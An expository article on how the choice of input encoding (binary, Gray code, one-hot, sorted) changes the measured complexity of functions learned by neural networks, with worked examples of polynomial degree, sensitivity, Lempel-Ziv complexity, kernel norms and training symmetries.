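# How Input Encoding Changes the Measured Complexity of Learned Functions

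## Functions, encodings and measures of complexity

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before it can sort photographs into cats and dogs, or whole numbers into odd and even, someone has to write each photograph or number as a list of numbers. A rule for doing this is an *encoding*, and there are many to choose from. The choice affects how easily a network learns and how simple the learned function appears when researchers measure it. The second effect matters because a popular explanation of why neural networks work as well as they do is that they favour simple functions.

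### Tasks, encodings and functions

A *task* assigns a label to each item in a collection, such as "odd" or "even" to each whole number. An *encoding* turns each item into a vector (a list of numbers), and a network computes a *function* from these vectors to labels. The network solves task t under encoding e if its function f satisfies t(w) = f(e(w)) for every item w. If the encoding changes but the task stays the same, f has to change to compensate. One task therefore corresponds to many functions, one per encoding, and these can differ in complexity.

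The integers from 0 to 7 are few enough to write out in full under four common encodings.

| Integer | Binary | Gray code | One-hot | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | 10000000 | 0000000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 | 01000000 | 1000000 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | 00100000 | 1100000 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 | 00010000 | 1110000 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 00001000 | 1111000 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 | 00000100 | 1111100 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 | 00000010 | 1111110 |
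| 7 | 111 | 100 | 00000001 | 1111111 |

Binary encoding writes each integer in ordinary base two. A Gray code also needs only three bits, but neighbouring integers always differ in exactly one bit. Going from 3 to 4 flips all three bits in binary and just one in Gray code. One-hot encoding gives every integer its own coordinate, so any two integers differ in exactly two places, however far apart they are. Sorted (or thermometer) encoding writes k as k ones followed by zeros, so the number of places where two strings differ equals the difference between the integers.

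A *re-encoding* replaces one encoding with another, and it is *lossless* if distinct inputs stay distinct. Moving between any two columns of the table is lossless, since no column repeats a string. In *Quantifying the effect of representations on task complexity*, Zilly, Hetzel and colleagues (2019) define a representation of the data as the output of an invertible map, so all representations contain the same information about the label. Sorting the bits within each string of the binary column is not lossless, because the strings for 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) all become 110. A task that depends only on the number of ones can still be computed from the sorted bits, but whether the integer is odd cannot, because 3 and 5 are odd and 6 is even.

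Binary and Gray code use all 8 three-bit strings, while one-hot encoding uses only 8 of the 256 eight-bit strings and sorted encoding uses 8 of the 128 seven-bit strings. A network still produces outputs for the unused strings, although they have no labels in the task, so some measures of complexity require an extra convention for handling them.

### Training and simplicity bias

Training starts with random parameters and a set of examples with known labels. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Gradient descent uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It moves all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep neural networks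 have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that modern networks have so many parameters that SGD routinely gets every training label right.

Many different functions can fit the same training data. A Boolean function maps a string of bits to a single bit, so with seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, roughly 3 × 10³⁸. After training on 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit perfectly, one for every possible labelling of the other 64. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency to end up with one of the simpler ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define it as a tendency of learning algorithms such as SGD, but researchers also use the name for a bias that appears before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*,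 randomly sampled the parameters of a small network with seven input bits up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. A few functions appeared many times, and all of the frequent ones were simple. The counts were consistent with an upper bound on the probability of each function f, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants that do not depend on f.

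For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, most of the evidence concerns how easily a small change of input flips the output. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which transformers learned less easily flipped functions than LSTMs, an older design that processes its input one symbol at a time. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a proof that a randomly initialised transformer with long enough inputs will practically always have some input at which no single change affects the output. FIRST, the function that returns the first bit, has no such input, because changing the first bit always changes the output. Trained transformers still learn FIRST at practical input lengths, so a bias at initialisation need not persist after training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026)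 mentions recent networks that favour complex functions instead, using special activation functions (the fixed nonlinear step inside each unit).

People invoke simplicity bias to explain *generalisation*, meaning correct answers on inputs outside the training set. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ fitting functions would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs, but one that favours simple functions will do well whenever the true function is simple. Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias in one kind of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution to make complex functions more likely. These networks generalised much worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, networks did badly with or without the weakened bias. This is fairly good evidence that the bias helps networks generalise, at least for small Boolean problems.

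A bias towards simple functions helps a network generalise only if what is simple for the network is also simple in the world. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that classical learning theory has theorems linking good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. Worse, a model with a short description under one encoding always has a long description under another, a difficulty that goes back to Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue".

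### Measures of complexity

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a neural network's function "simple", and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) treats defining simplicity as the fundamental obstacle to making practical use of simplicity bias. Researchers can choose from a handful of measures.

*Degree* comes from writing a function as a polynomial. Put 1 for each bit that is 0 and −1 for each bit that is 1. Every function of n such coordinates then equals exactly one polynomial in which no coordinate appears squared:

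f(x) = Σ c(S) · χ(S)

Here S runs over all sets of coordinates, χ(S) is the product of the coordinates in S, and c(S) is a number. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) defines the degree as the size of the largest S for which c(S) is not zero. *Parity*, which indicates whether the number of ones is odd, is the product of all the coordinates, so it has degree 3 on three bits. The majority vote of three bits, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, also has degree 3. If an encoding leaves some strings unused, several polynomials match the function on the strings that occur, and the convention is to take the lowest degree among them.

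*Sensitivity* at an input is the number of single-coordinate changes that flip the output. Averaging over all inputs gives the *average sensitivity*, which *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) relates to the influence of each coordinate:

I(f) = Σᵢ Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with coordinate i flipped) ]

Parity on n bits has average sensitivity n, the maximum, because flipping any bit changes the output. For a function with outputs 1 and −1, the influence formula in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) implies that I(f) = Σ |S| · c(S)². Average sensitivity is therefore the average size of the polynomial's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients, whereas degree is the size of the largest term, however small its coefficient. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent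 neural networks* (2026) uses both measures as proxies for the complexity of five-bit functions; computing them for every six-bit function is already infeasible. Sensitivity is hard to apply to real-valued inputs because there is no obvious way to "flip" 0.37. Haris and colleagues instead propose *noise stability*, which compares the outputs before and after adding a little random noise to all coordinates at once.

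*Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity* is computed from the list of outputs, without using the coordinates. The outputs for every input, in some fixed order, form one long string, which is split into words from left to right. Each word is extended for as long as it could be a copy of something earlier in the string, and ends with the first symbol that breaks the copy. A repetitive string therefore has few words. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading forwards and backwards, take the mean, and multiply by log₂N, where N is the length of the string. They assign a string of all zeros or all ones a complexity of log₂N. For parity on three bits, with the inputs in numerical order from 000 to 111, the string is 01101001. It splits into five words: 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1. The backward count is also five, so the complexity is 5 × log₂8 = 15.

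| Function of three bits | Outputs, inputs in numerical order | Degree | Average sensitivity | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 00001111 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| All three are 1 | 00000001 | 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

The measures disagree even with the encoding held fixed. The first bit is the simplest function in the table by degree, but "all three are 1" is simpler by the other two measures. Part of the reason is *label balance*, the number of inputs that receive each label. "All three are 1" outputs 0 on seven of its eight inputs, and few bit flips can change the output of such an unbalanced function.

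The *kernel norm* is at home with real-valued inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula that scores how similar two input vectors are, and networks of unlimited width behave, under suitable conditions, like learners built on a kernel. Collect the similarities between all pairs of training inputs in a matrix K and their labels in a vector y. Of all the functions that fit the labels exactly, the one with the smallest norm is f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y, where k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs; *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives the derivation. Its squared norm is

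‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y

If the fit need not be exact, the corresponding quantity is yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where λ is positive. *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes* (2021) uses this quantity as a complexity measure. Suppose there are two inputs, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. For an exact fit, the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y is about 1.05 if both labels are 1, and 20 if one label is 1 and the other is −1. By this measure, a function is complex when it gives similar inputs different values, and the encoding determines which inputs are similar.

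*Description length* counts bits. To send someone the labels of a data set, given that they already have the inputs, one can send a model p and then the corrections it needs. Marty and colleagues write the total as

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels given the model. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and uses half a bit more than necessary per label, while an exact rule takes 600 bits and uses no extra bits on the labels. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 1,000 examples, and the exact rule does after that. Marty and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour added, networks switched between features in the order this kind of calculation predicts. They also observe that the model's description length depends on the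 learner, because a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built into its basic operations.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the LZ count.

### The learner's encoding and the measure's encoding

Parity's LZ score of 15 comes from listing the inputs in numerical order. Listing the inputs with an even number of ones first changes the string to 00001111 and lowers the score to 9, the same as the first bit in the table, without any change to the network or its inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order "is not a feature of the function itself", but expect it to make a negligible difference when the ordering is simple, as numerical order is. That is reasonable for Kolmogorov complexity,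 because a program can include a short recipe for restoring the original order. An LZ count only detects repeated stretches of the string, so a simple reordering can change the score of a short string a lot, as it does for parity.

An experiment on simplicity bias therefore involves two encodings. The *learner's encoding* is the form in which the network receives its inputs. The *measure's encoding* is the form or order of inputs on which the complexity score depends. In the seven-bit experiment, the learner's encoding was a vector of seven bits and the measure's encoding was a numerical list of 128 inputs. With degree and sensitivity, researchers usually compute the score on the same coordinates the network receives, so the two encodings coincide, but either can be changed without the other. If the network's inputs are re-encoded and the list of outputs stays in its old order, every task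 keeps its LZ score, but the network may start to favour different tasks. Reordering the list changes the scores without affecting the network's behaviour, and sometimes reverses which of two functions counts as simpler.

Zilly and colleagues give a simple example. Let y = x² plus random noise, with x between 0 and 1, and let the learner be linear regression, which fits the best straight line. If the learner receives x, and the values of x are spread evenly, the best line is y = x − 1/6. It misses the curve by 1/6 at both ends and leaves a sixteenth of the variation in x² unexplained, which the regression treats as noise. If the learner receives r = x² instead, the line y = r matches the curve exactly, leaving only the random noise. Squaring is invertible between 0 and 1, so the re-encoding is lossless and both learners have the same information. (Between −1 and 1 it would not be, since −0.5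 and 0.5 have the same square.) Their extreme case is encryption, which need not destroy any information but leaves a data set nearly useless for learning.

The measure's encoding matters when someone measures how complex the fitted function is. The second learner returned y = r, which has degree 1 as a polynomial in r and degree 2 as a polynomial in x. An analyst who scores functions in terms of r will report that the learner produces only straight lines, while one who uses x will report that it can produce parabolas such as x² but not the line y = x.

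## Computing one function's complexity under several encodings

Three functions on the integers from 0 to 7 can show how much a complexity score depends on the encoding. The function *high* outputs 1 when the integer is at least 4, *odd* when it is odd, and *bit parity* when its binary form contains an odd number of ones. Each function outputs 1 for four of the eight integers and 0 for the other four, so label balance cannot explain any difference between their scores.

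| n | Binary | Gray code | High | Odd | Bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Degree in binary and Gray code

The polynomials use 1 for 0 and −1 for 1 in both the input bits and the labels. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the binary bits from left to right. An integer is at least 4 exactly when its first bit is 1, so high = x₁. It is odd exactly when its last bit is 1, so odd = x₃. Both polynomials have degree 1. Bit parity is the product x₁x₂x₃, which has degree 3.

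For Gray code the polynomials have to use the Gray bits instead. The first Gray bit equals the first binary bit. Each later Gray bit is 1 when the binary bit in that position differs from the one to its left. The product of two coordinates is −1 exactly when they differ, so

g₁ = x₁, g₂ = x₁x₂, g₃ = x₂x₃

Because every coordinate squares to 1, these equations invert to x₁ = g₁, x₂ = g₁g₂ and x₃ = g₁g₂g₃. Substituting these into the binary polynomials gives the Gray-code polynomials.

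| Function | Binary polynomial | Degree | Gray polynomial | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | x₁ | 1 | g₁ | 1 |
| Odd | x₃ | 1 | g₁g₂g₃ | 3 |
| Bit parity | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | g₁g₃ | 2 |

Odd is simpler than bit parity in binary but more complex in Gray code, although the re-encoding is lossless and the task has not changed. Average sensitivity gives the same six numbers, because flipping a bit changes a product's sign if and only if the product contains that bit. Longer integers widen the gap. With 16 bits, odd goes from degree 1 in binary to degree 16 in Gray code, while bit parity drops from 16 to 8.

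Low-degree functions are usually called simple because their terms involve few coordinates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes high-degree terms as "global interactions" and notes that a low-degree algorithm can only detect correlations with parities of a few coordinates. An integer's oddness depends on all its bits in Gray code but only one bit in binary, so whether an interaction is global depends on the encoding as well as the function.

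*Weak Parity* (2013) gives a way to find a function's degree without working out its polynomial. Some bits are held fixed while the rest vary. Among the resulting strings with label 1, the test counts those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number. The degree is the largest number of free bits for which the two counts can differ. For odd in Gray code, with all three bits free, the counts are 0 and 4, so the degree is 3. For bit parity in Gray code, they are 2 and 2, which rules out degree 3. Fixing the middle bit at 0 gives counts of 0 and 2, so the degree is 2.

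That test uses bits written as 0 and 1. Changing to 1 and −1 replaces each bit b with 1 − 2b, which cannot alter the degree, but it does alter the number of terms. Bit parity is a single term in ±1 coordinates. In 0/1 coordinates it has seven:

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2b₁b₂ − 2b₁b₃ − 2b₂b₃ + 4b₁b₂b₃

So anyone who measures complexity by counting terms has to say which numbers stand for the bits.

Gray code does not make functions more complex overall. There are seven parity functions on three bits, one for each non-empty set of coordinates, and Gray code only rearranges them.

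| Integers with label 1 | Degree in binary | Degree in Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 (high) | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 (odd) | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 (bit parity) | 3 | 2 |

Both columns contain three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The totals also match across all 256 functions of three bits. By the counting test, 186 have degree 3 in binary and 186 have degree 3 in Gray code. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove a general version that they call "representational no free lunch". If every task is equally likely, the average degree is the same for all encodings that are one-to-one re-encodings of each other on strings of the same length. Each encoding makes some tasks simple and others complex. As Zhang and colleagues point out, real tasks are not equally likely,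 so the theorem is little help in choosing an encoding. Gray code is better for someone who mostly asks whether a number lies between 2 and 5, while binary is better for someone who mostly asks about divisibility by 2 or 4.

These degrees also leave out the re-encoding step. Zhang and colleagues define a *realization degree* that includes it by adding the degrees of all the encoder's outputs. Converting binary to Gray code adds 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so computing bit parity through Gray code has a realization degree of 5 + 2 = 7, against 3 for computing it directly. They prove that direct computation never has the higher realization degree for a single task, so an encoder can lower the total only when enough tasks share it.

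*Analysis of Boolean Functions* also defines a polynomial degree in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and every parity is a sum of bits. This measure removes the disagreement between binary and Gray code. All seven functions in the table have degree 1 under both encodings, because each Gray bit is a sum of binary bits. Other lossless re-encodings can still change the degree. For example, if we swap the binary strings for 6 and 7, the last bit no longer shows whether the integer is odd. The correct formula becomes b₃ + b₁b₂ modulo 2, which has degree 2.

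### Sorted and one-hot inputs

Sorted encoding has seven coordinates t₁ to t₇, with tₖ equal to 1 when n is at least k and 0 otherwise. To compute any function of n, start from its value at 0 and add each change on the way up:

f(n) = f(0) + Σₖ [f(k) − f(k−1)] tₖ

This is a linear function, and its weights are non-zero only where the label changes between neighbouring integers.

- high = t₄
- odd = t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − t₄ + t₅ − t₆ + t₇
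- bit parity = t₁ − t₃ + t₄ − t₅ + t₇

For n = 5, the first five coordinates are 1, so the formula for bit parity gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. This is correct because 5 in binary is 101, which contains two ones.

Every non-constant function of n now has degree 1, so degree no longer distinguishes the three functions. The number of non-zero weights does, at 1 for high, 5 for bit parity and 7 for odd. Each function's weights are unique, because matching the eight labels gives eight equations in seven weights and a constant, and these have only one solution. The ranking is the same as under Gray code, although the scores differ.

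One-hot encoding also makes every function linear. The weight on each coordinate is the label of that integer, so high, odd and bit parity each have four non-zero weights and are equally complex by this measure.

Unused strings complicate average sensitivity. In sorted encoding, most single flips produce a string that stands for no integer. If only flips between used strings count, the score is again proportional to the number of label changes. In one-hot encoding, any two used strings differ in two places, so no single flip counts and every function scores zero.

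### One kernel, four encodings

The kernel norm yᵀK⁻¹y needs no convention for unused strings, because it only compares the inputs that occur. That makes it possible to apply one formula to all four encodings. Let the similarity of two inputs be

k(x, x′) = 2^(−d)

where d is the number of coordinates in which they differ. For 0/1 coordinates d is the squared distance between the inputs, so this is a Gaussian kernel, a standard choice. It is also *rotation-invariant*: rotating all the inputs together leaves every similarity as it was. With the labels written as 1 and −1 and all eight integers included, the squared norms are as follows.

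| Function | Binary | Gray code | Sorted | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Odd | 7.1 | 64.0 | 22.0 | 10.7 |
| Bit parity | 64.0 | 21.3 | 16.7 | 10.7 |

The meaningful comparisons are within a column, because the typical squared norm depends on the encoding. Averaged over all 256 possible labellings, the squared norm is 19.0 in binary and Gray code, 12.7 in sorted encoding and 9.7 in one-hot. Binary and Gray code have the same average because they use the same eight strings.

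**Binary and Gray code.** The norm separates into one contribution for each term of the polynomial because every parity χ(S) is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix K. The entry of Kχ(S) for input x is the sum of k(x, y)·χ(S)(y) over all strings y. Each y is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of x and a string z that has −1 exactly where x and y differ. Then χ(S)(y) = χ(S)(x)·χ(S)(z), and k(x, y) depends only on the number of −1s in z. So the sum equals χ(S)(x) times a number that does not depend on x. This number is the eigenvalue, and it depends only on the size of S, since reordering the coordinates does not change the kernel.

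For the kernel 2^(−d), each coordinate in S contributes a factor 1 − ½ to the eigenvalue and each coordinate outside S contributes 1 + ½. With three bits the eigenvalues for degrees 0 to 3 are 27/8, 9/8, 3/8 and 1/8. If λ stands for the eigenvalue, the squared norm of f is

‖f‖² = Σ c(S)² · 8/λ(|S|)

so a term with coefficient 1 costs 2.4, 7.1, 21.3 or 64.0, tripling with each extra degree. High, odd and bit parity are single terms, and their norms can be read straight from this list. Majority has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3, each with a squared coefficient of ¼, so its squared norm is ¼ × (3 × 7.1 + 64) = 21.3. Degree puts majority level with the parity of all three coordinates, while the kernel norm makes it three times cheaper.

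Only part of this is proven to carry over to neural networks. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, prove that on ±1 bits the kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks also have the parities as eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues that depend only on degree. But their theorem orders these eigenvalues only among even degrees and, separately, among odd degrees. Degree 3 is never simpler than degree 1, so bit parity is never simpler than odd in binary. In Gray code bit parity has degree 2, and the theorem does not determine whether that is simpler or more complex than degree 1 or 3.

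A lossless re-encoding can make a task impossible for a network that could otherwise do it. Yang and Salman found that the even eigenvalues vanish at initialisation for networks with an S-shaped activation called erf and no bias terms. Flipping every input bit of such a network reverses the sign of its output. The network can therefore compute bit parity in binary, where x₁x₂x₃ also changes sign, but not in Gray code, where g₁g₃ stays the same. Networks also don't always favour low-degree functions. In a 32-layer erf network with large weights, all the odd-degree eigenvalues were equal, so high, odd and bit parity would rank equally in binary.

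Encoding the bits as 0 and 1 also affects these network kernels, because the input vectors then have different norms. Yang and Salman show that this encoding amounts to adding a bias to the input and shrinking the first layer's weights, so they expect a stronger preference for low degrees.

Degree matters more for longer strings. Yang and Salman show that, for any fixed degree k, the eigenvalue typically shrinks in proportion to 1/dᵏ as the number of bits d grows, so the measured complexity of a degree-k term grows like dᵏ. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) uses the eigenvalues to show that the parity of all the bits is hard to learn for every rotation-invariant kernel. This result applies to the bits the learner receives, so if integers are given in Gray code, the hard function is whether the integer is odd, which is the parity of its Gray code bits.

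The kernel norm is a rough guide to how hard a function is for real networks to learn. Yang and Salman trained finite networks on polynomials of various degrees over 128 bits. The networks tended to do better at a given degree when the kernel assigned more of its total variance to that degree, but the relationship was not precise.

**Sorted encoding.** Two integers m and n differ in |m − n| coordinates, so their similarity is 2^(−|m−n|). The inverse of this matrix links only neighbouring integers, and the squared norm becomes

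‖f‖² = y₀² + Σₖ (yₖ − ½yₖ₋₁)² / ¾

The first term is 1. Each of the seven steps from one integer to the next adds 1/3 if the label stays the same and 3 if it changes. High has one change, for a total of 1 + 6/3 + 3 = 6. Odd has seven changes and totals 22, and bit parity has five and totals 16.7. The kernel norm and the number of non-zero weights therefore always rank functions the same way in this encoding.

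**One-hot encoding.** Every pair of different inputs is equally far apart, so the similarities take only two values: one when an input is compared with itself, another for all other pairs. This is true of any rotation-invariant kernel, since such a kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. With a for the difference between the two values and b for the similarity of different inputs, the matrix is

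K = aI + b11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. For N inputs its inverse is

K⁻¹ = (1/a) · [I − b/(a + Nb) · 11ᵀ]

as multiplying the two together confirms. The labels are all 1 or −1, so yᵀy = N. The sum of the labels, 1ᵀy, is the number of 1s minus the number of −1s; call it s. Then

yᵀK⁻¹y = (1/a) · [N − b·s²/(a + Nb)]

The formula depends on the function only through s, the label balance, which no lossless re-encoding can change. The functions high, odd and bit parity all have s = 0, so they all score N/a. For the kernel 2^(−d), a is ¾ and b is ¼, so that score is 8/¾ ≈ 10.7. A function that singles out the number 7 has s = 6 and scores 6.3, and a constant function scores 2.9.

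When b is positive, *entropy* gives the same ranking. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) defines a Boolean function's entropy from the fraction of inputs it maps to 1. Entropy is highest, at 1, when the labels are evenly split. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on ordinary seven-bit strings with targets that all had entropy 1, the error on new inputs still varied considerably and tended to rise with the target's LZ complexity.

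The one-hot formula also explains why a kernel learner generalises so badly from one-hot inputs. Suppose it has seen m of the integers, and s is now the balance of their labels. For every integer it has not seen, its prediction is

b·s / (a + mb)

If an encoding places all inputs equally far apart, a model can learn from examples which label is more common, but it cannot infer that 7 is odd from having seen 1, 3 and 5, because those numbers are no closer to 7 than the even numbers are.

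### Listing order and Lempel-Ziv complexity

For LZ complexity, the measure's encoding is the order in which the inputs are listed. In numerical order, the strings for high, odd and bit parity are the columns of the first table. There are two natural ways to use Gray code in the list, and they give different scores.

One Gray-code ordering of the integers 0 to 7 lists their ordinary binary strings in the Gray sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, which gives the order 0, 1, 3, 2, 6, 7, 5, 4. Another writes each integer in Gray code and sorts the resulting strings numerically from 000 to 111, which gives the order 0, 1, 3, 2, 7, 6, 4, 5.

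| Function | Integers in numerical order | Binary strings in Gray sequence | Gray strings in numerical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 00001111 (LZ 9) | 00001111 (LZ 9) | 00001111 (LZ 9) |
| Odd | 01010101 (LZ 9) | 01100110 (LZ 12) | 01101001 (LZ 15) |
| Bit parity | 01101001 (LZ 15) | 01010101 (LZ 9) | 01011010 (LZ 12) |

The string 01100110 splits into the four words 0, 1, 10 and 0110 whether it is read forwards or backwards, so its complexity is 4 × log₂8 = 12. Bit parity becomes an alternating string when the inputs are listed in Gray code order, because each step flips exactly one bit and therefore the parity.

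The last column matters most for experiments. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their 2025 paper, computes LZ complexity from an ordered list of inputs, as Valle Pérez and colleagues do. Suppose someone trains a network on Gray-coded integers. If they sort the Gray strings numerically, odd scores 15 and bit parity 12, the same ranking as by Gray degree. If they list the integers from 0 to 7, odd scores 9 and bit parity 15. Both are reasonable readings of "numerical order", but switching between them reverses which function is simpler.

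The problem persists with longer strings. In numerical order, bit parity splits into 5 words for three-bit integers, 7 for four bits and 9 for five, while in the Gray sequence it always splits into 3. With five bits, the complexity scores are 45 and 15. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected very simple orderings like the Gray sequence to make a negligible difference. They are probably right about most functions, since a simple reordering is unlikely to create a pattern in a string that has none. Highly structured functions are the exception, and they matter most in a study of simplicity bias.

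### Sorting a list of bits

Sorting the bits of a string also gives a row of ones followed by zeros, but this row preserves only the number of ones in the string. For three bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the sorted bits, so that sₖ is 1 when the original string contains at least k ones.

| Function of three bits | Degree before sorting | Formula after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is 1 | 3 | s₁ |
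| Majority | 3 | s₂ |
| All three are 1 | 3 | s₃ |
| Parity | 3 | s₁ − s₂ + s₃ |
| First bit | 1 | none |

After the bits are sorted, majority is a single coordinate and parity is an alternating sum, so both drop from degree 3 to degree 1. Part of this reduction only moves work into the sorting step, which has already computed the majority. Each of the sort's three outputs has degree 3 as a function of the original bits, so the sort has a realization degree of 9, as Zhang and colleagues define it. Reading off the majority brings the total to 10, compared with 3 for computing majority directly.

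The first bit was the simplest function in the table, but no formula can compute it from the sorted input, because 100, 010 and 001 all become 100. The functions that can still be computed are the *symmetric* ones, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* defines as those whose output stays the same under every reordering of the input bits. A symmetric function of n bits is determined by its output for each possible number of ones, from 0 to n, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ of them. That is 16 of the 256 functions of three bits, and 256 of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ functions of seven bits.

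If the bits within each binary string are sorted, bit parity is the only one of the three functions of n that can still be computed exactly. The best guess for both high and odd is then the majority of the three bits, which is right for six of the eight integers.

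## Finding the re-encodings a network cannot notice

Sorting a list of bits discards information that no network can recover, but some re-encodings change every input vector without changing the predictions of a network trained on them. Such a re-encoding is a *symmetry* of the learner. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, define it by comparing two training runs. The first run trains a network on labelled inputs and then predicts the label of a new input x. The second run applies a re-encoding g to every input, including x, keeps the labels, and trains the network from scratch. The re-encoding g is a symmetry if the second run's prediction for g(x) equals the first run's prediction for x, whatever the data. Training usually starts from random parameters, so the two predictions only need to have the same probability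 distribution over random starts.

Anyone measuring simplicity bias should work out the symmetries first, because they rule out some measures. Under a symmetry, a network is as likely to learn a function from the original data as to learn the re-encoded function from the re-encoded data. If a measure gives those two functions different scores, the difference does not reflect the network's bias. For example, the number of non-zero weights, which ranked functions in the sorted encoding, can change under rotation. The function x₁ has one non-zero weight, but rotating the inputs by 45 degrees turns it into 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, which has two. This count therefore cannot describe the bias of a network for which rotation is a symmetry.

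### Listing the symmetries

Four parts of the set-up matter: the first layer, the distribution of its initial weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and any penalty on large weights. For a *fully connected* first layer, in which each unit has a separate weight for every input coordinate, Li and colleagues list choices of the other three parts that produce each symmetry.

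| Re-encoding | Optimiser | Initial first-layer weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the signs of some coordinates | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric distribution | Any Lp norm |
| Reorder the coordinates | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, identically distributed | Any Lp norm |
| Rotate or reflect | SGD with momentum | Independent Gaussian | L2 |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

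A re-encoding is a symmetry if all three choices allow it. For example, SGD with an L2 penalty allows rotations, but if the initial weights come from a uniform distribution, the table guarantees only reorderings and sign flips.

This table covers some re-encodings of the integers from 0 to 7. Reading the binary digits from right to left reorders the coordinates, and swapping 0s and 1s flips their signs if the coordinates are 1 and −1. Changing from binary to Gray code fits none of the rows, because g₂ = x₁x₂ is not a linear function of the bits. With one-hot inputs, any reshuffling of the integers only reorders coordinates, so it does not affect training, even with Adam, and the kernel norm of a function can depend only on its label balance.

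### Why rotating the inputs makes no difference

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) prove the rotation symmetry in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* by following two training runs step by step. The first layer outputs Wx, where W is its weight matrix, and Z stands for all the later parameters. Let U be a rotation or reflection, so UᵀU = I. Run A receives the inputs x and starts from W₀ and Z₀. Run B receives the rotated inputs Ux and starts from W₀Uᵀ and Z₀.

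1. In run B the first layer's outputs are W₀UᵀUx = W₀x, the same as in run A. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers in both runs, and the predictions and losses agree.
2. In run A the gradient for W on one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs. Run B has the same δ but a different input, so its gradient is δ(Ux)ᵀ = δxᵀUᵀ.
3. After a step of size η, run A has W₁ = W₀ − ηδxᵀ. Run B has W₀Uᵀ − ηδxᵀUᵀ = W₁Uᵀ. Both runs make the same change to Z, because its gradient depends on the inputs only through the first layer's outputs.
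4. The two runs are now related just as they were at the start, so the argument repeats for every later step. After t steps, run B's prediction for Ux depends on WₜUᵀUx = Wₜx, and equals run A's prediction for x.
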